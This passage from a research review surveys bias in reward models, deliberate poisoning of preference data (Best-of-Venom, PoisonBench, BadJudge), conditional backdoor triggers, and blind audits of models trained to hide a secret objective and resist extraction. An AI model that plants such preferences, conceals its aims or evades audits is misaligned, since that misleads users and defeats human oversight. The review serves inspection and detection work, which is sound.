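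To see what the base models contributed, Kumar and colleagues asked each one directly which of two answers was better. One strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic" and another the reverse, but after training on Reddit data they all moved toward the same pattern. Christian's experiments had found that differences between base models survive a good deal of preference training. The two findings are compatible because the groups measured different preferences, and the Reddit data may have had a strong signal about those Kumar's group measured and little about those Christian's did.

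To fix this, the researchers made three copies of each training example, added random openings to the answers and kept the original labels. The openings then had far less effect on accuracy, and the reward model ranked ordinary answers about as well as before.

### Image reward models

Developers also use reward models to improve image generators. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied how this affects the people in the pictures. An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture for each noise pattern. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score.

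The researchers started with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for "a photo of a doctor". They optimised the noise to raise the score, and classified the person's apparent race before and after by comparing the image with photographs of people who had stated their own race. Of the images first classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimisation with a reward model called HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the researchers minimised the score instead, most non-White subjects stayed non-White.

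The classifier relies on CLIP's own image features, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the optimisation might partly change how CLIP encodes a picture without changing how the person looks to a viewer. However, the published examples do show visible changes. In another test, a reward model called PickScore led a separate classifier to flag more images as sexual, with the share rising by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

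On fixed sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was negative, such as "dishonest". The scores seem to reflect a preference for certain pictures, regardless of the caption's description of the person. The one-word answers showed a similar pattern, with some words scoring poorly as both the best and the worst thing.

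These biases probably come from the training data. HPS, ImageReward and PickScore learned from people's choices between images, and according to Abdel Magid and colleagues, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) had already found racial and gender preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore. Of the studies in this section, the one by Abdel Magid and colleagues comes closest to showing the effect on what users receive, since the pictures themselves changed. However, it optimised single images, and training a generator on these scores might have weaker or stronger effects.

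### The style of particular language models

A reward model never sees who wrote an answer, but language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and a score can depend on those. Fein and colleagues measured this in the five published reward models they had tested for length and sycophancy. They used ten language models from three families, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, as detectors of style:

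1. For each answer, compute the log-probability that language model m gives to the text, and divide it by the length of the answer in bytes. A higher value means that the answer is more like what m would write.
2. Subtract the median of the same quantity for the other nine language models. This removes the effect of text that every model finds easy to predict.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the result and the reward over all the answers.

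If Llama 3.1 assigns an answer a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median of the other models is −0.58, the relative value is +0.08, and the answer is unusually Llama-like. A positive correlation between this value and the reward means that the reward model tends to score Llama-like answers higher, and a negative one means that it tends to score them lower.

The researchers used 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. Ignoring sign, the correlation between a reward model's scores and a language model's style averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative, with particular language models. Squaring these figures gives the rough share of the variation in scores that style accounts for, about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the larger cases.

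These correlations are weak, and style may not be their only source. A language model may write in a certain way because that way is better, in which case its higher scores are justified. They also pool answers from 2,400 prompts, and scores from different prompts aren't comparable, so the correlations may partly reflect which prompts get high scores and which language models predict answers to those prompts well.

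The method needs the full probabilities of each language model, so outsiders can't apply it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models respond to those companies' styles too, since answers from the companies' models are common in preference data. An outsider could buy answers from the companies and score them, but would have to separate style from quality in some other way.

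Reward models also seem to favour answers from related language models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark used in the earlier sections, which includes answers from 20 language models. According to Fein's summary of the paper's analysis, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. Malik and colleagues also advise developers to build the reward model and the policy from the same family, because training can otherwise give much worse results. A developer who follows this advice will often have a reward model that slightly favours the way the policy already writes.

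Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, showed how preference data can teach this kind of favouritism. They used PRISM, in which people compared answers from 21 chatbots, and trained a reward model based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 25 times on different subsets. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. For each one they calculated

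memorisation = chance of the right ranking when trained on it − chance when not trained on it

If a reward model gives the right ranking a 90% chance after training on a comparison and a 30% chance without training on it, the value is 0.6. The reward model had to memorise that ranking because it couldn't infer it from general rules.

The researchers then looked for features that predict these values, and one of the strongest was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models had learned to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of quality, and they memorised the exceptions. This shortcut works fairly well for typical answers, because people did prefer the favoured chatbots on average. But the models did badly on unfamiliar comparisons in which a generally popular chatbot had lost, especially to one of the least popular.

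A second dataset had no such shortcut, because one model wrote all the answers to each prompt. Collecting comparisons this way would remove the source of the favouritism, but Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on that dataset memorised traits of a particular group of raters instead. The findings are associations and come from small models, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

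### What a tilt says about motive

Together, these results show how a company could unintentionally end up with a reward model that favours its own products. Suppose the company asks users to compare its chatbot with its rivals', and they prefer its chatbot. It then fits a reward model to their choices, starting from its own base model. The reward model will probably learn to treat the chatbot's style as a sign of quality, and it may also favour models from the base model's family. If the company later uses the reward model to judge a contest between chatbots, the company's chatbot will have an advantage.

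No study here tested whether reward models favour praise for a company or its products, which is a different attribute from style. But a preference for such praise could arise by accident, in the same way as the preference for lists, if the winning answers in the data mentioned the company more often than the losing ones.

A measured tilt is therefore weak evidence of motive when ordinary training often produces the same thing. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

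odds that the tilt is intended = odds before the test × (chance of seeing the tilt if intended / chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has deliberately slanted its reward model, and that the test would certainly detect a deliberate slant. If half of all ordinary reward models show a similar tilt, finding one raises that probability only to about 10%. If one in fifty does, it rises to 72%. These numbers are invented, but the inspector's conclusion depends on how common the tilt is in reward models that nobody slanted. Kumar's design suggests a way to find out, by training several reward models on the same data from different base models and seeing what they share. If a published reward model favours its maker far more than these models do, accident becomes a less likely explanation.

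Some would reply that motive makes no difference to the people who use the chatbot. This fits the policy formula, under which a half-point advantage for the company's products multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by about 1.6 at β = 1, whatever its origin. Two reward models with identical gaps between their scores would train the same policy. Yang's similar claim, that reward models with the same preference rankings train language models to the same outcome, is slightly too strong because the size of the gaps matters as well as the order.

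The reply is right about harm, so an inspector can report a tilt, and a developer can be expected to fix it, without proof of intent. Motive still matters for blame and for what is likely to happen next. A developer that slanted its scores by accident has no reason to resist a correction, while one that did it on purpose may look for a version that is harder to detect. Fein and colleagues observe that many biases follow from developers' decisions, and that some stay invisible without careful measurement. An accidental tilt can also become deliberate, if the developer measures it and then releases the reward model unchanged.

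## Reward models trained on purpose to favour a company or cause

When researchers plant a preference in a reward model, they know what an inspection should find and can check which tests detect it. Several groups have planted preferences for named companies, political causes or one party's chatbot. Most assume an outsider adds altered comparisons to public preference data. A developer working for a client could add the same comparisons, and the reward model would learn the same preference.

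### Six names, for and against

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to training a reward model that serves a client. For each of six names (Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees), they trained one reward model to favour answers that praised it and another to favour answers that disparaged it. They did this with two public datasets, which gave 24 reward models. The helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data has 44,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, and Stanford Human Preferences has 349,000 comparisons based on votes for Reddit replies. The altered comparisons made up 4.6% of the Anthropic data and 1% of the Reddit data.

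In each altered comparison, a language model had added the name to an otherwise ordinary answer. One answer about facial wrinkles ends with the claim that Coca Cola has been preventing thirst for over 130 years.

The researchers then checked, on new prompts, whether each reward model scored the answer with the name above the answer that people had originally preferred. They ran the same test on reward models trained without the altered data. The table gives averages over the six names.

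| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs | Praise beats the originally preferred answer | Criticism beats the originally preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data, untouched | 71.8% | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| Anthropic data, tilted | 71.8% | 95.2% | 80.4% |
| Reddit data, untouched | 72.6% | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| Reddit data, tilted | 72.7% | 91.2% | 88.5% |

For single names, the tilted models' rates ran from 71.4% to 97.0%, and both extremes were for Coca Cola.

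The tilt did not change accuracy on ordinary test data, so an inspector could not detect it from a benchmark score. Ordinary test pairs seldom mention the favoured name. If one pair in a thousand mentioned Coca Cola, a reward model that got every such pair wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, which still improved on an ordinary benchmark after preference training that included a planted stance.

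The untouched models are just as important for an inspector. The one trained on Reddit data already preferred the answers with names about two thirds of the time, which someone who tested only that model might mistake for a deliberate slant towards Pfizer or Shell. It can't have been favouring the companies, because it favoured criticism of the names slightly more often than praise. It more likely preferred the writing, since Google's PaLM 2 wrote the versions with names and Reddit users wrote the originals. In the Anthropic data, where a chatbot wrote the originals, the untouched model usually preferred those.

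A result of 65% would therefore be normal for one of these reward models but far from normal for the other. The planted effect is the difference from the untouched model. That difference was 21 to 29 points on the Reddit data and about 65 points on the Anthropic data.

The researchers also tested whether the bias was specific to the name by replacing each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, Merck for Pfizer and BP for Shell. The biased models then chose the answer with the name less often, 63.8% of the time instead of 87.8% on the Anthropic data and 75.4% instead of 89.8% on the Reddit data, so the bias was partly specific to the original name. The models had probably also learned to favour answers that mention similar organisations, because 63.8% is still far above the 22.2% of the time that the unmodified Anthropic model chose answers with the original names. The reward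 model trained on Reddit data to favour criticism of Coca Cola chose criticism of Pepsi about as often (86.9% against 87.1%).

Comparing a reward model's scores for a suspected client with its scores for the client's rivals will understate the tilt if it spills over to those rivals. An inspector therefore also needs to compare the suspect model with a clean one.

An inspector also needs to check the tone of the mention. In a simpler version of the experiment, the reward models learned to favour any mention of the name. On average, they scored a mention in the wrong tone above the originally preferred answer at least 98% of the time. An inspector who tested only praise would report that such a model favours the company, when it would also favour insulting mentions.

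### What the policies learned

Baumgärtner's group trained an 11-billion-parameter policy against each biased reward model. The policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the highest-scoring one, and the policy was trained on the selected answers. The group repeated this three times. They counted a policy as having learned the preference if the share of its top-scoring answers that mentioned the name in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%.

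Praise spread in 11 of 12 cases and criticism in 7 of 12, for a total of 18 of 24. On the Anthropic data, at least 99.5% of the top-scoring answers praised the name by the end, whichever name it was. Nobody would need the weights to notice a chatbot that praises Shell in every answer, and a real client would presumably want something less obvious.

The failures may be more useful to an inspector. The reward model trained to favour praise of Coca Cola on the Reddit data chose the favoured answer 94.0% of the time, yet after three rounds only 6.1% of its policy's top-scoring answers praised Coca Cola, up from 3.2% at the start. Rare answers can stay rare despite high scores. Testing the reward model directly would reveal a preference that the chatbot hardly shows here, but might show after another round of training or with a different starting policy.

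With one exception, policies learned the bias only when their reward model chose the favoured answer at least 82.8% of the time. That figure is a rough guide to how strong a reward model's bias must be to pass to the policy, but it comes from one training method and one size of policy.

The policies had also seen some of the altered answers before the reward model was used, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution. To check this, the researchers used an untouched reward model to select among the same policy's answers. It seldom selected the ones with the name until most of the answers contained it. The tilted reward model therefore accounted for much of the effect in the early rounds.

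### Less than 1% of the data

The formatting study by Zhang and colleagues found that even fewer examples can create a preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons containing no bold text or lists, then added a small number in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version.

| Added data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
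|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to create most of the preference for lists. Policies trained with the biased reward models then used more of the formatting, although the starting policy already tended to use bold text and lists.

The result may not apply directly to companies. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about the formatting, but a well-known company's name will already appear in ordinary preference data, in both winning and losing answers, so a hundred slanted pairs might have less effect. The formatting result is probably a better guide for a small company that the data never mentions.

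Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, changed only which answer some labels marked as preferred. For a reward model based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama, changing 0.3% of the labels was enough to promote their chosen answers almost every time. In their other tests, on simulated control tasks and product recommendations, the share they needed to change varied widely.

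It is therefore hard to argue that a reward model is clean on the grounds that nearly all of its training data is clean. An outsider with the weights also can't use the strength of the preference to infer how much data was altered.

### Preferences that appear only on some prompts

A preference that applied to every prompt would be easy to find. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, planted conditional ones. They trained 22 language models with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, after altering 3% of it so that answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt contained a certain phrase. For each model they trained a clean twin in the same way on unaltered data, and used it to define both of their measurements:

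effect = mentions by the altered model when the phrase is present − mentions by the clean twin

side effect = size of the difference between the two models when the phrase is absent

Averaged over the four topics, the effect ranged from 0.7 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter Yi model to 81.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The side effect was below 2 points for most models, so without the phrase they behaved much like their twins.

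The effect also varied within one model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters mentioned Trump 86.1 points more often than its twin, but Tesla only 5.6 points more often. An inspector who tests for a preference for one company and finds nothing learns little about other preferences, even if someone tried to plant them all in the same way.

Another of the group's experiments is more encouraging for inspectors, because it suggests they may not have to guess the exact condition that triggers a behaviour. The group trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. The models were also unhelpful when it gave 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared in training. On a helpfulness scale, Llama 3 scored about 63 for the years before 2024 and 28 for 2026. Since nearby prompts can set off the same behaviour, varying the topic, date and apparent user of a prompt is an easy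 way to look for it.

Fu's group trained its models with DPO, so an outsider could inspect only their implicit reward. For ordinary reward models, the classifiers in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* could detect a planted trigger word, but the researchers had trained the classifiers on examples containing that word, which an inspector would have only if they already knew what was wrong.

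### Evaluators that favour one party's chatbot

A company may care more about its chatbot beating competitors than about praise for its products. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a preference for one chatbot in evaluators, which are language models that score answers from 1 to 5. They trained the chatbot to include a recognisable marker in every answer, such as a rare word or a particular style, then trained the evaluators on data in which answers with the marker got high scores.

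When the researchers used a rare word as the marker and altered 10% of the training data, the chatbot's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. GPT-4o mini, which had no such training, gave the same answers a score of 1.6. Altering just 1% of the data raised the chatbot's average from 1.4 to 4.6. The researchers could also make the evaluator give a competitor's chatbot the lowest score almost every time.

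The effect grew with the researchers' control over the data. When they could only contribute text, the chatbot received the top mark for about 1% of its answers. This rose to 25% when they could also set the marks, and to 94% when they also chose which examples to alter. A developer has all of this control over its own reward model's training data, so experiments in which an outsider tampers with public data may understate what the developer could do.

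Planting a preference affected the evaluator's accuracy more here than in Best-of-Venom. Tong's group measured how often the evaluator agreed with GPT-4o mini on 80 ordinary answers. Agreement was 42.5% before the preference was planted and fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual runs ranged from 20% to 55%. When the evaluator instead chose between two answers, agreement fell from 78.8% to 53.8% under full control. A crudely planted preference can therefore damage the evaluator enough to lower its benchmark score, although a low score would not reveal the cause.

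The evaluator reacts to the marker, not to what an answer says about the company, so scoring paragraphs of praise would reveal nothing about this kind of preference. The better test is to score real answers from the maker's chatbot and its rivals with both the suspect model and independent evaluators. A gap as large as 4.9 against 1.6 would be obvious, but a modest gap would be harder to interpret because ordinary reward models also respond a little to the style of particular chatbots.

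Tong and colleagues found a simple remedy that requires access to the evaluator's weights. They averaged those weights with the weights of a second evaluator built from the same base model, and the chatbot's average mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6. An outsider might turn this into a test by merging a suspect reward model with a related one and seeing which preferences disappear. The researchers did not try this as an inspection method, and harmless quirks might disappear too.

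### When the reward model itself looks clean

All the experiments so far altered the preference data directly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes another route, which starts from the policy. Developers often collect preference data by having raters compare the policy's own answers. Suppose a policy tends to promote a brand in its good answers but not in its poor ones. Raters will choose the good answers, but the labels won't record why, so the reward model will learn to reward the promotion as well as the quality.

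To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to behave this way, using the word "AI" in place of a brand. On prompts containing a common phrase, its better answers used the word and its weaker ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers. In 41.2% of the comparisons only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the losing one did. The pattern was similar when people ranked the answers. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the version without it in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content.

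The reward model trained on these comparisons preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of 1,000 new counterfactual pairs, with a bias strength of 0.61 points. Training the policy to score well on this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. The researchers also planted promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, as well as political messages such as populism. Each became more common when a reward model trained on the policy's answers picked the best of several answers.

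An inspector with the weights of that reward model would find the preference with an ordinary counterfactual test. The researchers then replaced that model with four published reward models, including one from Skywork, that had never been exposed to the policy's answers. On counterfactual pairs, all four preferred the version without "AI". But when these models were used to choose among the policy's own answers, the share containing "AI" still rose, because those answers were better. It stopped rising when the researchers made answers with and without "AI" equally good.

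A reward model can pass every counterfactual test for a company's name and still help to train a policy that promotes the company. To detect this, an outsider needs the policy from before reinforcement learning, and has to compare the reward model's scores for many of the policy's answers to the same prompt. It is a warning sign if only the high-scoring answers mention the company.

The researchers used this idea to build a detector that looks for answers that fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one, and the trigger phrase was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts. But its false positive rate in identifying the affected prompts was 56%, so they do not consider it a practical tool yet.

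When Hahm and colleagues used the tampered preference data to train two ordinary policies, the share of answers with "AI" rose only from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Most of the large increase seems to need both the reward model and a policy that already links quality with the planted feature. The researchers engineered that link, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in normal training.

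### Where a clean comparison could come from

Nearly every result in this section depends on a model that nobody had tampered with, and such a model is not neutral about companies. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 language models about 42 kinds of product. They said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open training pipelines, DPO moved the models towards the recommended brands by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. Parikh suspects the brand preferences come from the language models that judged the answers.

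A reward model that favours Brooks over Nike would not be unusual. Comparing models from different companies is more informative. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. These models are policies, not reward models, so the results show where to look but not what the reward models favour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), even unmodified language models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal to a chosen politician when auditors prompted them to.

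An outsider can also train the comparison models. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, work this out for image classifiers. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority gives a company a dataset and a training recipe, and checks whether the model it gets back has a hidden behaviour:

1. The authority trains a small pool of models on its own machines, some clean and some with a planted behaviour. Fewer than 30 are enough.
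2. It measures how differently each pair of models responds to a set of test inputs.
3. It gives each model a suspicion score, which is the median of its distances from the clean models.
4. It sets the alarm threshold where the share of altered models caught plus the share of clean models passed is highest.
5. It scores the company's model and compares the result with the threshold.

Comparing models with a pool of clean ones often separated clean and altered models completely. The authority needs the pool to know how much difference is normal, because two clean training runs never give quite the same model.

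An outsider could retrain a reward model for comparison only if the developer had published the preference data and the training recipe. Ai2's Tülu 3 release comes close to this. But if the published data contained the altered comparisons, every retrained model would learn the same preference, and the suspect model would look normal. Retraining on the published data can therefore reveal only a preference that was added some other way. To detect one that came from the data, the inspector also needs reward models trained on other data.

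Newer methods compare the networks directly, but they were tested on language models, not reward models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a separately trained reference model and ranks groups of prompts by how unusual the difference is. For a model that had learned to exploit its grader, the top-ranked group was prompts that disclosed automated grading criteria. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed the weights and flags any model that exceeds the highest value found in a clean model. This threshold at first flagged two of six other clean models. After the researchers adjusted for the usual size of weight changes in clean models, it flagged none of the six and still caught every altered model in that run. For the Qwen models they tested, the threshold came from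 a single clean model.

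## Blind audits of models with a planted aim

In most experiments with planted preferences, the researchers who planted the preference also ran the tests, so unlike an inspector of a real model, they knew what to look for. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, reported by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one group trained a language model with a secret aim and four teams who didn't know the aim investigated it. The model was a policy, not a reward model, but its aim was to please reward models. The experiment is also the best evidence so far on how much an inspector's access matters.

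### Planting the aim

The group wrote 52 invented claims about what reward models like. Reward models supposedly score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and score answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. The training had three parts:

1. A language model wrote documents that present the claims as fact, such as paper abstracts, company memos and a food blogger's post about chocolate. The group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, on these documents.
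2. The group trained the model to act on 47 of the claims, first with example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 preferences.
3. To keep the aim secret, the group made one of the 47 claims a rule that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to effects of flawed training. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to extract the aim.

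The researchers used the other five claims to test whether the model had learned an aim or only a set of habits. After training, it acted on those five much more often than before, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The researchers also gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for code blocks, and asked it about a different article. The model tended to work the new preference into its answer, more than it did when the article described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians.

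### Four teams, three successes

The teams had about a day for open investigation. The organisers then planned to point out one odd habit, the model's tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself, and give the teams about two more days to explain it and list related habits. A report counted as correct if it traced the habit to the claims about reward models and identified more than 90% of them.

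Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples contained 4.5 million passages of general text, of which 0.01% came from the invented documents, and about 80,000 examples from the later training. The organisers asked one of these teams not to use sparse autoencoders. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only prompt the model and read its replies.

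| Team | Access | Hours with at least one person working | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the aim through an autoencoder feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Found it through odd behaviours, then a feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Found it through prompts, then a keyword search |
| 4 | Conversation only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Did not find it |

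For the three successful teams, the hours run until they discovered the invented documents. Listing the claims was easy after that.

Team 1's result came from one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features were active. After looking through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about biases in reward models. The training passages that activated it included the invented documents.

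Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities, such as recommending films at the end of unrelated answers. It then looked for features that were active when these oddities appeared. One of those features led the team to 44 training examples in which the organisers had forgotten to delete the tags around private notes. Finally, the team wrote a prompt listing the oddities, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was one for reward-model biases.

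Team 3 used prefilling, in which the inspector writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. It began the answer with a private note, "I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study that the documents cite. The team was already planning to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study" when it found the documents by luck, through a search for a made-up name that the document-writing model had overused. It would probably have found them soon anyway.

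Team 3 never used the weights, so the clearest difference between its access and Team 4's was the training data, which Team 4 lacked. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits and never explained the one about poems. It couldn't rule out that training had taught each habit directly, because it couldn't see that some habits had no examples in the data. The task could be done through conversation alone, since the model described the Oxford study when asked about it by name, but Team 4 never came across the name.

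With only four teams of different sizes and backgrounds, the game can't show how much of the gap came from access and how much from the people. The data also made the task unusually easy because it stated the aim in plain words. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into a search engine that ranks passages by similarity of meaning, and an invented document ranked 20th. That search didn't use the model, so Team 1's fast result isn't good evidence for autoencoders. Autoencoders did have an advantage when the inspector had only an example of odd behaviour. A chat containing a chocolate recipe activated a relevant feature, while a search using such a chat usually failed.

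### The replication and a larger test

Anthropic did not publish its model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and released the model and data. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. They then trained the model on conversations in which an automated questioner had tried to extract the aim.

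Before this last stage, the questioner often got the model to reveal the aim. Afterwards this almost never worked, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answers. Two other methods that had partly worked on Anthropic's model essentially failed on the Llama version. With Anthropic's model, letting it write the user's side of the conversation had exposed the claims in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person text about an assistant had done so in 11.4%.

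An autoencoder trained on the original Llama, which had not been trained on the invented documents, still provided a possible clue. Among the 20 features most active where the assistant's turn begins, one also fired on the invented documents and when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or quoted a country's population in brackets. In the original model, this feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, so an inspector might have passed over it. The researchers didn't run a blind game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

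Conversation alone did better in a larger test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught the behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the models not to reveal it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess matched the behaviour.

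With ordinary chat, the inspector succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many plain-text passages for the audited model to continue outside the chat format. Tools that read the network's internals helped less, and one meant to steer the model toward honesty cut success to 22.3%. Self-promotion and flattery were among the easiest behaviours to find because they appeared in ordinary answers, so a chatbot that constantly praises its maker is a poor test of an inspector's methods. Most public chatbots don't let users continue raw text, so outsiders may not have the tools that worked best here.

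### Comparing the model with its base

When an outsider has both the fine-tuned model and its base model, the differences between them can show what training changed. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining, their method of counting the words whose scores fine-tuning raised most, to the Llama replication of Anthropic's model. The scores are the raw numbers that a language model converts into next-word probabilities. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and record the 100 words whose scores rose most at each position. The resulting words matched at least a third of the 52 claims, and these are some of the most frequent:

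| Word | Share of positions where it was among the most raised | Related invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | All the claims concern AI reward models |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise a feature of this programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They favour chocolate in recipes |
| atomic | 11.5% | They favour atomic numbers in brackets after chemical elements |
| decimal | 10.8% | They favour numbers with a decimal place |

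Arithmetic problems brought out the word "odds", which matches a claim about how to express probabilities. Multilingual text brought out colour names, which match one of the five claims that the later training left out.

This ranking is closely related to the implied reward described in the section on one-word answers. Converting scores to log probabilities shifts every word at a position by the same amount, so ranking words by the difference in scores gives the same order as ranking them by the log ratio of their probabilities. Christian and colleagues weighted that ratio by probability to push junk words down the ranking. Diff Mining instead counts over tens of thousands of positions, which favours words that training raised almost everywhere. A rare word like "Kotlin" can still rank high with this method, whereas the weighting would have ranked it low.

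A list of words only suggests where to look, however. An inspector can't tell from "Kotlin" whether the model likes or dislikes something about the language, and "aluminum" would hardly make anyone think of atomic numbers. Kocher's group matched the words to the claims using the full list of claims, which a blind inspector wouldn't have. In a separate experiment, on a model trained on false facts about baking, a language-model investigator did better with the list of words than without it.

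### Amplifying a faint preference

Some preferences barely affect a model's answers unless a user raises the right topic. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted two of these, for owls and for the soft drink Fanta, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They gave one copy of the model an instruction such as "If asked what your favorite soda is, always answer Fanta" and trained a second copy to match the first copy's probabilities when completing number sequences. The training text never mentioned drinks. They stopped training when the second copy often named Fanta when asked about soda but almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

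To expose the preference, the researchers added a small block of adjustable numbers to the unaltered base model. The block acts like 16 extra tokens at the start of every prompt. They adjusted the numbers until the base model imitated the suspect model as closely as possible on 5,000 everyday prompts. The block is too small to reproduce everything that training changed, so it mostly picks up the most consistent difference. Two automated auditors then questioned the suspect model and the imitation, with 30 sessions for each pairing of auditor and model, and the researchers counted the sessions in which the auditor named the right preference.

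| Auditor | Owl: suspect model | Owl: imitation | Fanta: suspect model | Fanta: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 37% | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| The investigator from AuditBench | 13% | 30% | 17% | 67% |

Copying the suspect into a full-size model also raised the preference for Fanta, but Petri found it in only 47% of sessions. The larger copy could also learn not to show the preference on other topics, as the suspect had. The small block still worked after the suspect was trained further on mathematics, with a detection rate of 93% for owls. It helped less on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it raised detection from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

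The planting method may have made the aims easier to recover, because an instruction at the start of a prompt affects a model through the same mechanism as the added block. Talaei's group warns that amplification may be weaker for preferences that come from altered training data or hidden triggers.

Petri, the first auditor, is a general tool in which one language model questions another and scores the conversations. Its default instructions target misbehaviour such as deception and sycophancy. Talaei and colleagues state that the default version underreports planted preferences because it neither looks for them nor scores them. They don't give its detection rate, but the AuditBench results are consistent with this. An investigator that also had Petri's default findings succeeded slightly less often than one with ordinary chat, 30.9% against 35.5%. The defaults do cover favouritism toward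 a model's own developer, but they would be more likely to miss a preference for a client's soft drink.

Talaei's group replaced the defaults with instructions that tell the auditor to expect a planted preference and to ask many short, separate questions about favourites. This is a lot of help. According to the paper, the auditors never received a category close to the answer, yet two of the five instructions mention drinks, animals and brands. An auditor told to expect a preference may also find one that isn't there. In about a quarter of sessions, the auditors reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. The researchers therefore advise against flagging a model after a single positive session and count how often independent sessions reach the same conclusion.

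### Are planted aims easier to find?

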